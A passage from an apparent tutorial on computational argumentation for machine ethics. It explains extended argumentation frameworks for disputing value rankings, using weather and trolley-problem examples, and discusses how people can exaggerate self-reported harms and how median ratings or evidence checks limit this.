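When the tests presented a conflict from each side in turn, the model often favored whichever side was narrating. This is a serious problem for a system that asks people to describe the harm they would suffer, even though the tests used everyday conflicts and fables rather than rankings of deaths, and a larger model might do better.

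### Arguing about the ranking itself

In most argumentation systems, the ranking is fixed before the argument starts, so nobody can challenge it from within the system. Sanjay Modgil removed this restriction with extended argumentation frameworks, in which an argument can attack another argument's attack. Modgil and Bench-Capon apply this idea to rankings of values in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*.

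A disagreement about the weather shows how arguments can challenge a ranking. The BBC forecasts sunshine in London and CNN forecasts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. One speaker says that the BBC is more trustworthy. This is a reason why CNN's forecast should not defeat the BBC's, rather than evidence about the weather, so it attacks CNN's attack on the BBC's forecast. The other speaker replies that CNN is statistically more accurate, which attacks the BBC's attack on CNN's forecast. The two claims about reliability also attack each other, because they express opposite preferences. Finally, the second speaker argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This settles the conflict between the two claims in CNN's favor, so the program accepts that it will rain.

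The definition of defeat changes accordingly. For a set of arguments S:

A defeats B relative to S exactly when A attacks B and no argument in S attacks that attack.

The same approach works for two rival rankings of the deaths in the trolley problem. As before, D is the argument for diverting the trolley and N is the argument against it. Three more arguments concern the ranking:

- R₁: five deaths are worse than one, however they come about. So D is stronger than N.
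- R₂: killing one person is worse than letting five die. So N is stronger than D.
- E: the railway authority adopted R₁ after a public consultation, and no such process supports R₂. So R₁ is stronger than R₂.

D and N attack each other, as do R₁ and R₂. There are also three attacks on attacks:

| Argument | Attack it cancels |
|---|---|
| R₁ | N's attack on D |
| R₂ | D's attack on N |
| E | R₂'s attack on R₁ |

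Nothing attacks E, so the program accepts it. E cancels R₂'s attack on R₁, while R₁'s attack on R₂ stands, so the program accepts R₁ and rejects R₂. R₁ then cancels N's attack on D. D's attack on N stands because the program has rejected R₂, the only argument that could cancel it. The only preferred extension is {E, R₁, D}, so the program diverts the trolley.

Without E, there are two preferred extensions, {R₁, D} and {R₂, N}. The program is deadlocked again, but the disagreement is now explicitly about the ranking. The same happens if someone defeats E, for example by showing that the consultation left out track workers, the people most likely to be on a side track.

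People can keep taking the argument to higher levels, for example by disputing whether a public consultation is a good way to choose a ranking. The program reaches a verdict only if the dispute ends with a preference that nobody successfully challenges. A designer who wants people to be able to contest the ranking therefore also has to decide who may add arguments, and until when.

Modgil and Bench-Capon show that ordinary argumentation software can handle these frameworks if the arguments form separate levels, as they do here. The designer replaces each attack of X on Y with a chain of three attacks that passes through two new arguments, "X is not acceptable" and "X defeats Y". An argument for preferring Y to X then attacks "X defeats Y". The software that Pisano and colleagues tested on the murder case also turns attacks into arguments, but only the attacks that a preference affects, which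 keeps the network smaller.

Sometimes the parties can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a ranking, because some arguments survive under every ranking of the values. For example, if *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*, and *a* is an argument from life while *b* and *c* are arguments from property, then *a* survives whichever value ranks higher. In earlier dialogue games, anyone defending *a* still had to commit to a ranking.

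Modgil and Bench-Capon describe a game that avoids this. The opponent attacks *a* with *c*. The defender first replies that life outranks property, and the opponent answers that property outranks life. The defender then withdraws the claim about life and points out that *b* defeats *c*. The opponent could answer only if *a* defeated *b*, which is impossible if property outranks life, as the opponent has just claimed. The defender wins without taking a position on the ranking.

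### Overstating a harm

If a system gets its weights from the people affected, as the contractualist framework can, those people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a clinic has one free appointment, and two patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 so that a program can decide who gets it. Ana's pain is 7 and Boris's is 5. If Ana reports 7 but Boris reports 8, his argument defeats hers and he gets the appointment. If each expects the other to exaggerate, both report 10, and the ratings don't show who is in more pain.

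Systems that compare only the strongest individual claims are especially vulnerable to exaggeration, because one inflated claim can change the verdict. If ratings have a maximum, adding up the claims in a large group reduces the effect of one person's exaggeration, but people can still exaggerate together.

A designer can ask many people in advance how bad a type of harm is, and use the middle rating instead of the average. If five people rate a harm at 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the average is 4.6 and the middle rating is 5. If the last person reports 60 instead, the average rises to 15.4, but the middle rating stays at 5. Using the middle rating protects the ranking from a few extreme answers, though not from a coordinated majority. It also ignores that the same injury can be much worse for some people than for others, as a broken finger can be for a pianist.

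When the ranking is agreed in advance, people cannot directly inflate the weight of a harm, but they can still misdescribe their situation. For example, Boris might falsely claim to have a broken rib. Because this is a factual claim, an X-ray can provide an argument against it.

Liao and colleagues also guard against circular claims to priority. Suppose the police have priority in emergencies, and they argue that a recorded conversation counts as an emergency. They could then use that priority to defeat any objection to their claim. Jiminy prevents this by requiring the claim to survive without that priority. If the claim and an objection attack each other, though, either can survive, so the dispute may remain open.

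These checks work best for harms that leave evidence. An X-ray can show a broken rib but not how much it hurts, so a clinic that counts only the harms it can verify will tend to give pain too little weight.
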